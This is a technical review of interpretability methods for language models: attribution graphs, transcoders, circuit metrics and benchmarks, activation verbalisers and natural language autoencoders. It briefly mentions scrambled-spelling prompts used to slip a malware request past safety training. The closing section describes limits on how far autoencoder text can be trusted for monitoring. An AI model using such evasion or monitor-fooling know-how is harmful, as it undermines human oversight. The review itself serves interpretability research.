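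The result is a local replacement model, whose activations and output match the original model's exactly on this prompt. The construction guarantees this match, so it is not evidence that the two models compute the answer the same way.

After these changes, the only nonlinear step left is the threshold that decides whether a feature is active. The direct effect of a source feature *s* on a target feature *t* is then

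edge(s → t) = a_s × w(s → t)

Here a_s is the source's activation. The weight w adds up all the linear routes from the vectors the source writes to the vector the target reads, both along the residual stream and through attention heads. Suppose the source has an activation of 2 on an earlier token, and a head gives that token half of its attention. Suppose also that what the head would copy at full attention, per unit of activation, has a dot product of 0.8 with the target's encoder vector. This route then contributes 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8.

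The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the most likely output tokens. The edges into a feature add up to its value before the threshold. For example, if a feature has edges of 0.8 from one feature, −0.3 from a second feature and 0.4 from an error term, its value before the threshold is 0.9. One backward pass from a feature gives all the edges into it.

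Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node to add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and a node's influence on the output is the total strength of all paths between them. If A is the matrix of rescaled edges, the influences are the entries of

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

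For example, suppose a token supplies 0.25 of the output's input directly and 0.75 of the input to a feature that supplies another 0.5 of the output's input. The token's total influence on the output is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625.

By default, the researchers keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This leaves roughly a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. The calculation ignores whether an influence is positive or negative, so the remaining nodes can include some that worked against the answer.

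The researcher then labels the remaining features, groups those with the same role on this prompt into "supernodes", and follows the strongest paths. Features may belong together if they activate on similar texts, promote similar tokens or have similar edges. Ideally, the members of a group promote one another and push later nodes in the same direction.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When the prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", "Dallas" features promoted "Texas" features, and "capital" features promoted "say a capital" features. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features both promoted "say Austin" features. There was also a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features, found using a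 similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

A graph can also show that researchers' expectations were wrong. The researchers asked the model for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and it ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The researchers had expected it to choose the rhyme only when it reached the end of that line. Steering these features changed the last word only when they did it at the line break. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they studied.

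### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and traced how it reached its answer, 95. They labelled the features using grids of each feature's activity on all two-digit addition problems, so these labels are more reliable than usual.

One path deals only with the final digits. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 promote a feature for that pair of digits, "_6 + _9", which promotes features for sums ending in 5. Other paths carry the approximate size of the two numbers, at low and moderate precision, and lead to features for sums near 92. Together, the paths promote features for sums ending in 95, since 95 is the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

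The "_6 + _9" feature is a kind of lookup table, and there is a mathematical reason for this intermediate step. If a feature reads the two numbers *x* and *y* directly, its value before the threshold has the form

v(x, y) = p(x) + q(y) + c

It follows that

v(1, 4) + v(2, 3) = v(1, 3) + v(2, 4)

A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to be above its threshold on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But then it would also be wrongly active on at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. The model therefore can't get from the separate numbers to a general feature for their sum in one step. It can first detect particular pairs of digits and then combine the pairs that have the same sum.

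The researchers tested this account by reversing the activations of one group of features at a time in the original model. Suppressing the final-digit features of either number weakened the whole final-digit path but left the features for sums near 92 mostly intact. Suppressing the features for approximate size weakened the size paths but not the final-digit path. This is good evidence that the paths are largely separate.

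The answers are harder to interpret. When the researchers suppressed the "_6" features, the model confidently answered 98. It seems to have kept the approximate size and added 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same reasoning, suppressing "_9" should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The researchers warn against reading much into such patterns.

The lookup step is not specific to this prompt. Part of each edge depends only on the transcoder's weights, which connect both "_7 + _8" and "_6 + _9" features to features for numbers ending in 5. Outside narrow tasks such as addition, these weights are harder to use. Millions of features share the residual stream, so many pairs of features have large weights between them even though they are never active together.

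### How a wrong description changes the explanation

The researcher uses the descriptions only to label the nodes, decide which ones to group, and put the paths into words. A wrong label therefore doesn't change any node or edge, but it can make the final explanation false.

This nearly happened with the addition graph. When Ameisen and colleagues looked only at ordinary texts, they mistook a "_6 + _9" feature for a "sum ends in 5" feature because of what followed it in those texts. With that label, the explanation would skip the lookup step and go straight from the final digits of the two numbers to the final digit of the sum, a computation that a single layer of features cannot perform.

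Suppressing the feature on the same prompt might not reveal the mistake, because a drop in the score for 95 would fit both labels. Testing a different problem, such as 37 + 58, would reveal it, because a feature for sums ending in 5 should be active there and a "_6 + _9" feature should not. The researchers also confused features with different levels of precision. They expect such mistakes to be worse in less exact areas, such as the many subtly different kinds of refusal, where nobody can list every possible input.

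Grouping depends on descriptions too. Ameisen and colleagues found 12 prompts that Haiku completed with "during", but no feature was active on all of them. A "say 'during'" group could therefore contain different features on different prompts, linked only by their description. The edges between groups are weighted combinations of the edges between their members, so moving one feature to another group can change the simplified diagram even though the full graph stays the same.

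Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before they measured the effects of interventions, so they could not adjust the labels or groups to fit the results. They call their short labels very rough. They also report gaining satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from that quarter.

### What attribution graphs leave out

Because the method freezes attention, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with another "Aunt". Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". It omits the important step, that a head attended to that token because "Aunt" came before it.

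The omission is worse on a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Further work found three features that are active on correct answers, and interventions showed that they are crucial, but how they direct attention is still partly a guess.

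Features that stay inactive can also matter. Haiku has "can't answer" features, and features for familiar people and questions suppress them. To explain why the model answered a question, or why it made up an answer, a researcher has to know what kept the "can't answer" features off, but the graph includes only active features. One remedy is to compare a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about the invented "Michael Batkin" and add to the graph any feature that is active on either prompt.

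Error terms hide part of the computation. They have edges going out but none coming in, so a path traced back from the output stops when it reaches one. When Ameisen and colleagues traced Haiku's refusal of a scrambled-spelling request for malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the researchers could not find what had activated the refusal features. Transcoders trained on ordinary text do poorly on unusual text like this, which people often write when trying to get round a model's safety training.

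### Tracing why attention moves information

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, address the part that attribution graphs freeze. Their method, ACC++, looks for what caused a head at one token to attend to another. A head's attention score for a pair of tokens is a sum over matched pairs of directions:

score = Σ σₖ (x_d · uₖ)(vₖ · x_s)

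Here x_d is the residual stream at the token the head writes to, and x_s is the residual stream at the token it reads from. The directions uₖ and vₖ and the strength σₖ come from the head's weights. If the readings along uₖ and vₖ are 2 and 3 and the strength is 0.5, that pair of directions adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score.

The residual stream is a sum of the outputs of earlier parts of the model, so ACC++ can treat each part's output along each direction as a separate candidate "signal". It ranks the signals by their estimated effect on the head's attention, then removes them in that order until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges in the circuit, and ACC++ repeats the process for the attention heads that produced them. This requires only one forward pass and no transcoder.

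To describe a signal, Franco and colleagues search a text collection for the token pairs that score highest on it and ask a language model what those pairs have in common. A judge then uses the description to try to tell the high-scoring pairs from random ones. The researchers tested this on prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary".

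| Model | Signals tested | Median accuracy of the judge | Signals counted as interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 13,406 | 0.70 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 15,316 | 0.65 | 50% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 22,223 | 0.60 | 31% |

A signal counted as interpretable if the judge accepted the high-scoring examples significantly more often than the random ones. This test is easy to pass because random examples are easy to reject, and the researchers say that it separates signal from noise without fully measuring quality. Some descriptions are also vague. For example, in the circuit for the Dallas question in Gemma 2 2B, an important signal at "Dallas" is described as "predictable continuations", which does not mention Texas.

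Tracing prompts one at a time revealed differences that an average would hide. GPT-2's circuits depended heavily on the order of the two names, while Pythia's depended on small changes in wording. When the researchers gave a model the task in four languages, it used many of the same heads but often with different signals. But the nodes in these circuits are whole attention heads and MLPs, so ACC++ doesn't show what happens inside an MLP, which transcoder features cover.

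### Labelling and grouping circuits automatically

Labelling and grouping the features in one attribution graph by hand can take a researcher one to two hours. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave the work to GPT-5 mini. It described each transcoder feature in a Gemma 2 2B graph, using five texts that activate the feature and the output tokens that the feature promotes and suppresses. It then proposed groups for the 50 most influential features, assigned the rest in batches, and merged or removed groups in a final pass. This cost about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for one with nearly 600 features.

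The researchers compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, a judge read a group's description and picked out which of 10 feature descriptions belonged to the group. The judge was right 67% of the time for human groups and 83% for automatic groups of similar size. But the automatic system formed its groups by comparing feature descriptions, so this test favours the automatic groups. When the judge picked out activating texts instead, it scored 82% for both kinds of group.

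The system also found the middle step, such as "Texas", on 97 of 100 questions about capitals. Suppressing the groups for this step lowered the probability of the right answer, and amplifying them raised it. The system could place 60% of the nodes in groups when it used transcoder features, but only 22% when it used neurons.

This method ignores the edges of the graph. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses information from the circuit itself. For each neuron in a Llama 3.1 8B Instruct circuit, it calculates how much each prompt token contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each likely output token. Two neurons belong together only if they are similar in both respects, so their similarity score is the harmonic mean of their input and output similarities. A pair with similarities of 0.9 for inputs and 0.1 for outputs scores 0.18, compared with 0.5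 for an ordinary average. This helps to keep neurons with opposite effects in separate groups. With 16 groups, neurons with opposite effects made up 0.1% of the pairs within groups, compared with 14.4% for a standard clustering algorithm.

Language models then describe what activates each group and what it promotes. For eight groups in the capitals circuit, Arora and colleagues scored human and automatic descriptions by how well a model could use them to predict these contributions. The average correlations were almost the same for inputs, at 0.78 and 0.77, but the automatic descriptions did better on outputs, with 0.81 against 0.65. The automatic system keeps the best-scoring of several attempts, which gives it an advantage. People still have to choose the number of groups.

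*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) labels features by testing them on new prompts. A language model writes four or five variations on the original prompt, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin", and fixed rules assign each feature a role according to where it is most active. The rules labelled one CLT feature in Gemma 2 2B "Say (capital)" because, on the variations, it was also active on "the" and "as", always just before "capital". On the original Dallas prompt it was most active on "is", which could suggest a feature for that word.

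To test the groups, they suppressed those for one state, amplified those for Texas, and checked whether the model named Austin. It did so for 40 of 49 states with the automatic Texas groups, for 38 with Texas groups that people had made, and for none with random features. The human groups were nearly as effective as the automatic ones despite containing only 21 features, compared with 458 in the automatic groups for the same graph. Both versions used automatic groups for the suppressed state, because only the Dallas graph had human labels.

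Across all pairs of states, 73% of swaps succeeded. The same rules worked for 78% of swaps between book authors but only 19% between painters' first names. In each case, the researchers tried several combinations of groups and strengths and counted the best. They did the same with the random features, which succeeded in less than 8% of swaps on every task.

Patel and colleagues also tried their system on about 200 addition problems. Only 12 of the 1,885 groups had names that described a mechanism, such as carrying a digit. About 65% of the names referred to tokens in the prompt, such as particular digits or the plus sign, and most of the rest referred to producing a number. Yet the groups scored well on the same tests as before, at 87% for picking out feature descriptions and 70% for picking out texts. These tests measure whether the members of a group belong together, and a group can pass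 them without helping to explain the answer.

The labels may not be the only reason the structure is missing. In Patel and colleagues' examples, Gemma predicted only the first digit of the sum, such as the "5" of 519 for 114 + 405. The final digits of the two numbers matter little for that prediction, so the graphs may not have contained a final-digit path like Haiku's. A fairer test would use a model that produces the whole sum as one token.

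## How to test an explanation of behaviour

An explanation of a behaviour should include everything the model needed to produce the output, describe only steps the model took, and be simple enough for people to follow. Ameisen and colleagues consider these requirements separately and call them sufficiency, mechanistic faithfulness and interpretability.

Sufficiency and faithfulness are easy to confuse because many papers call a circuit "faithful" if it reproduces the model's output. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), for example, defines a circuit as the smallest part of the model's computation whose behaviour on a task is faithful to that of the whole model. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls this behavioural faithfulness and distinguishes it from explanatory faithfulness, which also requires the intermediate steps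 to match. Two programs may both multiply correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by long multiplication. A description of the first would predict every answer the second gives but would be wrong about how the second works.

### Completeness and replacement scores

A direct test of sufficiency is to replace all the model's MLPs with transcoder features and check whether it still predicts the same next token. The 18-layer model did so on 50% of selected prompts. An attribution graph always matches the original output because it includes error terms, so the relevant measure for a graph is the share of the output that came through features rather than error terms.

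Ameisen and colleagues measure this with two scores. Both use the rescaled edges described earlier, where the inputs to each node add up to 1. Let B(v) be the total strength of all paths from node *v* to the output token. In the form given by *Cross-Layer TopK*, the scores are

replacement = Σ B(e), summed over the prompt's tokens *e*

completeness = Σ B(v) f(v) ÷ Σ B(v), summed over the features and the output token

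Here f(v) is the share of a node's input that comes from tokens and features rather than error terms, and B is 1 for the output. Every path traced back from the output ends at either a prompt token or an error term, and the replacement score is the share that ends at prompt tokens.

Suppose that the output gets 0.75 of its input from one feature and 0.25 from an error term. The feature gets 0.8 of its own input from the prompt and 0.2 from another error term. Then

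replacement = 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60

completeness = (1 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.8) ÷ (1 + 0.75) = 0.77

Completeness is higher because it gives partial credit. It counts the feature as an explained input to the output, even though a fifth of the feature's own input is unexplained. (Arora and colleagues' measure for neuron circuits is also called completeness, but there a good circuit scores near 0.)

The two scores differ most when paths are long. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which continues with "telephone", a graph from a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. A graph from single-layer transcoders had a similar completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of 0.37. This is probably because single-layer transcoders produce longer paths. On another prompt, their paths averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 2.3 for the CLT. If each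 step keeps 80% of the influence, two steps keep 64% and four steps keep 41%.

Pruning lowers both scores, because the nodes it removes then count as errors. Ameisen and colleagues pruned one graph, for another invented acronym, to four different sizes:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

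Making the graph smaller trades sufficiency for interpretability. A person can inspect 55 nodes one by one, but a graph of that size leaves more of the computation unexplained than a larger one does.

The simplified diagrams in published case studies are even smaller, and Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score them. The diagrams often omit features that are necessary but uninteresting, such as those for "this is a math problem". A good score for the graph therefore doesn't mean that the short account most readers see would also score well. Neuronpedia's versions of both scores come closer to testing that account because they give credit only to features that someone has placed in a group, as Birardi and Paulo explain.

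### Comparing scores

A replacement score means little without the number of active features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* points out that a graph containing all of a model's neurons scores 1.0. It has no reconstruction error, but it is far too large to read.

The number of active features can also change the ranking of dictionaries. *Cross-Layer TopK* compares four CLT designs on the same 100 prompts for Qwen3-8B-Base. The JumpReLU version rebuilt the MLP outputs worst, leaving 32.2% of the variance unexplained, but had the second-highest replacement score, 0.589. It used 452 active features per token, while the others used 360 or fewer. The extra features gave its graphs more paths through features. The highest-scoring design reached 0.617 with 360 active features per token.

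Scores from different studies are even harder to compare. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which introduces an open-source library for training CLTs, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. Both scores are higher than those for Qwen3-8B-Base, but GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B are much smaller models, and the Qwen test left out prompts with easily predicted answers.

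One measure of sufficiency can also improve while another gets worse. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), a collection of replications published on Neuronpedia, describes an experiment in which GPT-2 transcoders were trained further so that the model's output would change less when they replaced all its MLPs at once. The KL divergence between the original and changed output probabilities fell from 0.33 to 0.20, so the outputs matched better. But the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705, which means the graphs explained slightly less.

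### Changing the original model

A high replacement score doesn't show that the original model computes the answer as the graph describes. To test whether it does, Ameisen and colleagues ran three experiments in which they changed features and compared the effects.

In the first test, they ablated each active feature in turn on 20 prompts and measured how much the original model's output probabilities changed. A feature's total influence in the graph predicted this change better than its activation or its direct link to the output did.

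In the second, they ablated each feature and recorded what happened to later features. The influence in the graph agreed fairly strongly with the measured effect: their rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both put the pairs of features in the same order. But both quantities ignore sign, so the correlation doesn't show whether the graph correctly distinguished features that promote one another from features that suppress one another.

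In the third experiment, the researchers made the same change in the original model and in the local replacement model, then compared the resulting changes in later layers. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences then grew from layer to layer, and the error in the size of the effect grew much faster than the error in its direction. The researchers suspect this happens because the replacement model freezes the numbers that control vector length. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on this test, although they rebuild activations more accurately. The effects a graph shows many layers away therefore need more checking than those it shows in nearby layers.

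Some of the agreement in such tests comes from how they are set up. Ameisen and colleagues kept attention patterns fixed during their interventions, as in the graph. A feature's direct effect on a later feature then depends on the same weights that gave the edge between them, so the experiment is almost certain to confirm that edge. Suppose a graph shows that feature A promotes B, B promotes C, and C promotes the answer. Suppressing A is almost certain to reduce B, so the researcher learns more from checking whether C and the answer drop too. Even if they do, the experiment can't show what would have happened if attention had been free to change.

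The interventions in the case studies also made the explanations easier to confirm. Setting features to zero often had too little effect, so the researchers usually multiplied their activations by −1 or a more negative number. In the "DAG" example, suppressing the "say _A" group had only a minor effect until they multiplied its activation by −5. They usually changed whole groups of features at once, and applied the change over the range of layers where it had the largest effect. They then checked whether other groups and the output moved in the expected direction, but didn't require the size of the movement to match. They describe this degree of validation as very coarse.

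### When mechanisms run in parallel

A feature can contribute to an output even if ablating it leaves the output unchanged, because the model may have another way to reach the same answer. Suppose the model gives the answer whenever a signal reaches 1, and two separate paths each supply 1. Removing either path alone changes nothing, but if both are removed, the model no longer gives the answer. Each path is sufficient but not necessary, so someone who ablated them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

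The researcher can reveal the redundancy by running the test in the other direction, starting with both paths switched off and restoring one at a time. Either path alone brings the answer back. If the signal had to reach 2 instead, removing either path would destroy the answer, and restoring only one would not bring it back. Using both tests therefore distinguishes paths that can replace each other from paths that have to work together.

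Ameisen and colleagues often saw several mechanisms contribute to the same output, so they do not require each part of an explanation to be necessary for that output. Ablating a feature can also understate its role if previously inactive features become active and compensate.

An older definition of completeness was designed to detect missing parts. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* gives the formula, which comes from Wang and colleagues' work on how GPT-2 chooses between two names:

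incompleteness = |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

F is performance on the task, C is the circuit, M is the whole model, and K is any set of parts in the circuit. The researcher removes K from both C and M and compares their performance, which should be similar for every possible K. Suppose an explanation includes only one of the two parallel paths. Removing that path destroys the behaviour in the circuit but changes nothing in the whole model, which shows that the circuit is missing something. Checking every set is impractical, because a circuit with just 20 parts has about a million of them.

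The result also depends on what replaces the removed activations. The same post gives the example of a part that has the same nonzero output on every prompt in the dataset. If the researcher leaves this part out of the circuit and sets its output to zero, the circuit is likely to fail. If the researcher instead uses its output from another prompt, nothing changes and the circuit scores very well. Setting the output to zero tests whether the model needs it at all, while using the output from another prompt tests whether it carries information that distinguishes the prompts. A circuit's score is therefore incomplete unless the type of ablation is reported with it.

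### Benchmarks for circuits

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a common test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, because researchers had measured circuits in so many ways. The benchmark uses four tasks: choosing between two names, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. Each prompt is paired with a fixed second prompt, which often has a different answer. Activations from the second prompt replace those outside the circuit, so all methods are tested with the same kind of ablation.

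The benchmark doesn't judge a method by a single circuit. It takes circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and calculates the faithfulness *f* of each. As in Arora and colleagues' formula, this is the share of the model's preference for the right answer that the circuit keeps. Two scores then combine the results:

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

Here *k* is the proportion of the model's connections that are in the circuit, running from 0 to 1. A circuit can have a faithfulness above 1 if it leaves out parts of the model that work against the right answer. CPR (circuit performance ratio) rewards this, while CMD (circuit-model distance) penalises it because such a circuit doesn't behave like the model.

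The difference can be large. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results from a competition based on the benchmark. On the name task in Gemma 2 2B, one standard gradient-based method had a CPR of 3.20 and a near-perfect CMD of 0.04. These scores can't come from the same circuits, because an average faithfulness of 3.2 means an average distance from 1 of at least 2.2. The circuits that best produce the right answer are therefore different from those that best imitate the model, and only the second kind are suitable for explaining what the model does, including its mistakes.

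A circuit that imitates the model's output may not contain the right connections. The benchmark includes a small model that researchers trained to solve the name task with a known circuit. On this model, the gradient-based method scored 0.71 at distinguishing true connections from false ones, where 1 is perfect and guessing scores about 0.5. The same method had CMD scores of 0.01–0.04 on the name task in four ordinary models, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits. The models differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a circuit can match behaviour very well while including many wrong connections.

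These circuits mostly consist of whole attention heads and MLPs, so they test which parts a method selects, not how anyone describes them. A second part of the benchmark is closer to testing described features. A method has to find where a model represents a given variable, such as the country a city is in. The test then changes the variable there and checks whether the model's answer changes as it should. Distributed alignment search, a supervised method that learns where to intervene from examples of the variable, did best. Such examples give supervised methods an advantage, but they don't explain why SAE features did no better than single coordinates of the activation vector. That result is a reason to test an SAE feature's role before building an explanation on it.

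Readable circuits can have the same problem. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates Gao and colleagues' main results on models whose weights are mostly zero, but presents evidence that the small circuits found in those models do not match the models' true computations.

### Toy models with a known mechanism

It is hard to show that an explanation of a real language model's behaviour is wrong, because nobody knows the true mechanism. Researchers can instead use a toy model whose mechanism they have chosen, and check whether a transcoder recovers it.

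Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, used a model that returns the absolute value of each number in a list. It does this with two neurons per number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A transcoder trained on random lists learned almost exactly these features. Olah then made 5% of the training examples the same list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned an extra feature for that list, although the original model treats it like any other. The false feature lowers the sparsity penalty because one active feature can replace three.

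The transcoder's output for the repeated list was still right, so a reconstruction test would not have exposed the false feature. But a slight rise in the first number should raise only the first output, whereas the false feature raises all three. Olah therefore added a penalty for differences between the Jacobians of the model and the transcoder. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output responds to a small change in each input. The penalty removed the false feature, though some of the other features remained slightly wrong. Olah calls the work very preliminary. If a real model is in superposition, its Jacobian will also contain interference between concepts, which a transcoder should not copy exactly.

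CLTs may have a more specific bias. Lange, Dearstyne and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a two-layer model that computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer works out the two XORs, and the second combines them. Their CLT reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Eight first-layer features served as a lookup table that went straight from the inputs to the final answer. The original model can't do this: removing its one second-layer neuron makes it fail. Single-layer transcoders recovered the correct second step.

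Lange and colleagues blame the sparsity penalty, which depends on the length of a feature's decoder vectors when they are concatenated into one vector. Concatenating four decoder vectors of length 1 gives a vector of length 2, so one early feature that writes to four layers incurs about half the penalty of four separate features. A CLT can therefore reduce the penalty by moving later steps into early features. This can also inflate the replacement score, because skipping real steps shortens the paths and shorter paths tend to score higher.

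The evidence from real models is mixed. In GPT-2 small, Lange and colleagues' CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while single-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. But in the CLTs that *Cross-Layer TopK* tested on Qwen3-8B-Base, the number of active features peaked in the middle layers. The strength of the bias probably depends on the model and on how the CLT was trained.

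### From one prompt to a general mechanism

Even a faithful graph covers only one prompt. *The Circuits Research Landscape* compares attribution graphs to "execution traces", records of what a program did on a single run. A graph can show how a model added 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers. Other researchers studied many addition problems together and found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs of the same task show separate features for combinations of digits. Transcoders can break up geometric structures like the helix because they are trained to preserve information, not the shape of the space. A set of graphs might therefore miss the pattern that connects them, even if each graph is accurate for its own prompt.

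Replications on other models show that attribution graphs work outside Anthropic. They are weaker evidence that the graphs' explanations are faithful, because they also rely on transcoders and share any bias that transcoders have. In 2025, researchers released libraries for making attribution graphs of open models, and by the time of the Neuronpedia collection users had made more than 7,000 graphs on the site. The replications reproduced many of the original findings, although some parts were impossible to interpret, error terms often blocked important paths, and the behaviours were usually simpler than those in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

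To establish a general mechanism, a researcher has to predict what will happen on new prompts, including some where the mechanism should not operate. Lange and colleagues did this after tracing why Gemma 2 2B continues the text of the MIT software licence with "sell". Graphs from single-layer transcoders included features for lists of present-tense verbs. The researchers had a language model write 20 new prompts containing such lists and 20 without them. The features were active in the expected places on 11 of the prompts with lists and on none of those without. Suppressing the features changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on a made-up licence.

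This is good evidence that the features are not specific to the MIT licence, although the nine misses mean that "lists of present-tense verbs" is too broad a description. A CLT had no equivalent of these features, and its graph for the same prompt suggested that the model had memorised the text. The interventions favour the explanation based on the features, but Lange and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out memorisation without knowing the true circuit.

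## Going from activations to text in one step

The staged approach needs a trained dictionary, descriptions of its features and a way to trace how those features interact. In a newer approach, researchers skip the dictionary and train a language model, called a verbaliser, to take an activation vector as input and write about it in ordinary sentences.

### Training on questions with known answers

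The first one-step methods involved no training. Researchers inserted an activation from one prompt into a model that was processing another, then read the text the model generated. This works only sometimes, because the model was never trained with activations inserted at that position.

In *LatentQA* (2024), Pan, Chen and Steinhardt trained a verbaliser to do this. They chose part of the activations' content in advance so that they would have known answers to train on. As Barez and colleagues describe it, a commercial language model writes a prompt that gives the target model some property, along with a question and answer about that property. If the prompt tells the target to talk like a pirate, the question might be about the target's tone. The verbaliser is given the question and the target's activations, but not the prompt, and learns to produce the answer.

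Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalisers on a wider mix of about 1 million examples. There were three kinds of question:

- what a system prompt had told the assistant to do, using the LatentQA data
- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive
- which tokens came just before or after the ones that produced the activations

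The last kind needs no labels, so any text can supply examples. To insert an activation **v**, the researchers add it to the oracle's own residual stream **h** at a placeholder token, after rescaling it to the same length:

**h**′ = **h** + ‖**h**‖ × **v** ÷ ‖**v**‖

They then tested whether oracles could report facts that were not in the prompt. They fine-tuned target models on biographies of 100 invented people, gave them a prompt containing only a person's name, and asked the oracle for details such as that person's favourite food or sport. The oracles had not seen the biographies. For the open models, the oracles answered about 14% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% for an untrained verbaliser. This suggests that the oracles read a few of the answers from the activations. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracles often guess wrong without indicating uncertainty.

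Many other tests can be passed without activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) used questions from earlier work, such as which currency a country uses. A verbaliser trained on the LatentQA data answered 64% correctly from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. Llama also scored 64% when given only the original text and the question.

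In another experiment, they trained the verbaliser on facts about invented people that the target model had never been given. When given the target's activations, the verbaliser still produced the trained answers 12–45% of the time, depending on the topic. These answers must have come from the verbaliser, since the target did not have the information.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

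Training a verbaliser on questions with known answers limits what it can learn, and a question can also hint at its own answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues removed the questions. Their method, developed at Anthropic, trains two models together. The activation verbaliser (AV) writes a text from an activation, and the activation reconstructor (AR) is trained to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Together they form an autoencoder like an SAE, but with English in the middle instead of a list of feature activations. The researchers call each text an "explanation", although it is closer to a description of one activation.

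The loss is the average squared error of the round trip:

loss = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖², where z is a text sampled from AV(h)

The researchers first rescale every activation h to length 1. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained, the same measure used for SAEs.

Both models start as copies of the target. In the verbaliser, the activation replaces one token's vector in a fixed prompt for generating a description. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one under study. Its input is the description inside another fixed prompt, and a learned linear map with an added constant turns its activation at the last token into the reconstruction.

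Training has two phases. The first is a warm start, because an untrained verbaliser writes nonsense. The researchers cut texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise each one by describing the four or five features that would most help a language model predict what came next. The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from the activations at the cut-off points, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. After this phase, the reconstructions typically explain 0.3–0.4 of the variance in the activations.

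The second phase needs no summaries. Each step works as follows:

1. The verbaliser writes several texts for each activation.
2. The reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each text.
3. Ordinary regression adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its errors.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the verbaliser, with the negative of the squared error as the reward.

The verbaliser needs reinforcement learning because it affects the loss only through the words it samples. Suppose it writes four texts about one activation, with errors of 0.10, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.30. Training makes the first text more likely and the last less likely, and has little effect on the two with average error. A penalty also keeps the verbaliser's word choices close to those it learned in the warm start.

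By the end of this phase, the autoencoders for three Claude models explained 60–80% of the variance. The texts also became more informative, though sometimes only slightly. For Claude Opus 4.6, a judge that read only the texts correctly answered 86% of classification questions about the input, up from 83% after the warm start.

### Why good reconstruction does not guarantee true text

The reconstructor needs a text that lets it work out which activation the text came from. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that such a text can still be wrong about what the activation represents or does. Suppose the verbaliser swapped the words "king" and "queen" in everything it wrote, and the reconstructor swapped them back before reading. The reconstructions would be just as good, but the texts would mislead a human reader. Denamganaï (2026),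 in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proved more generally that no reconstruction score can show whether the words have their ordinary meanings.

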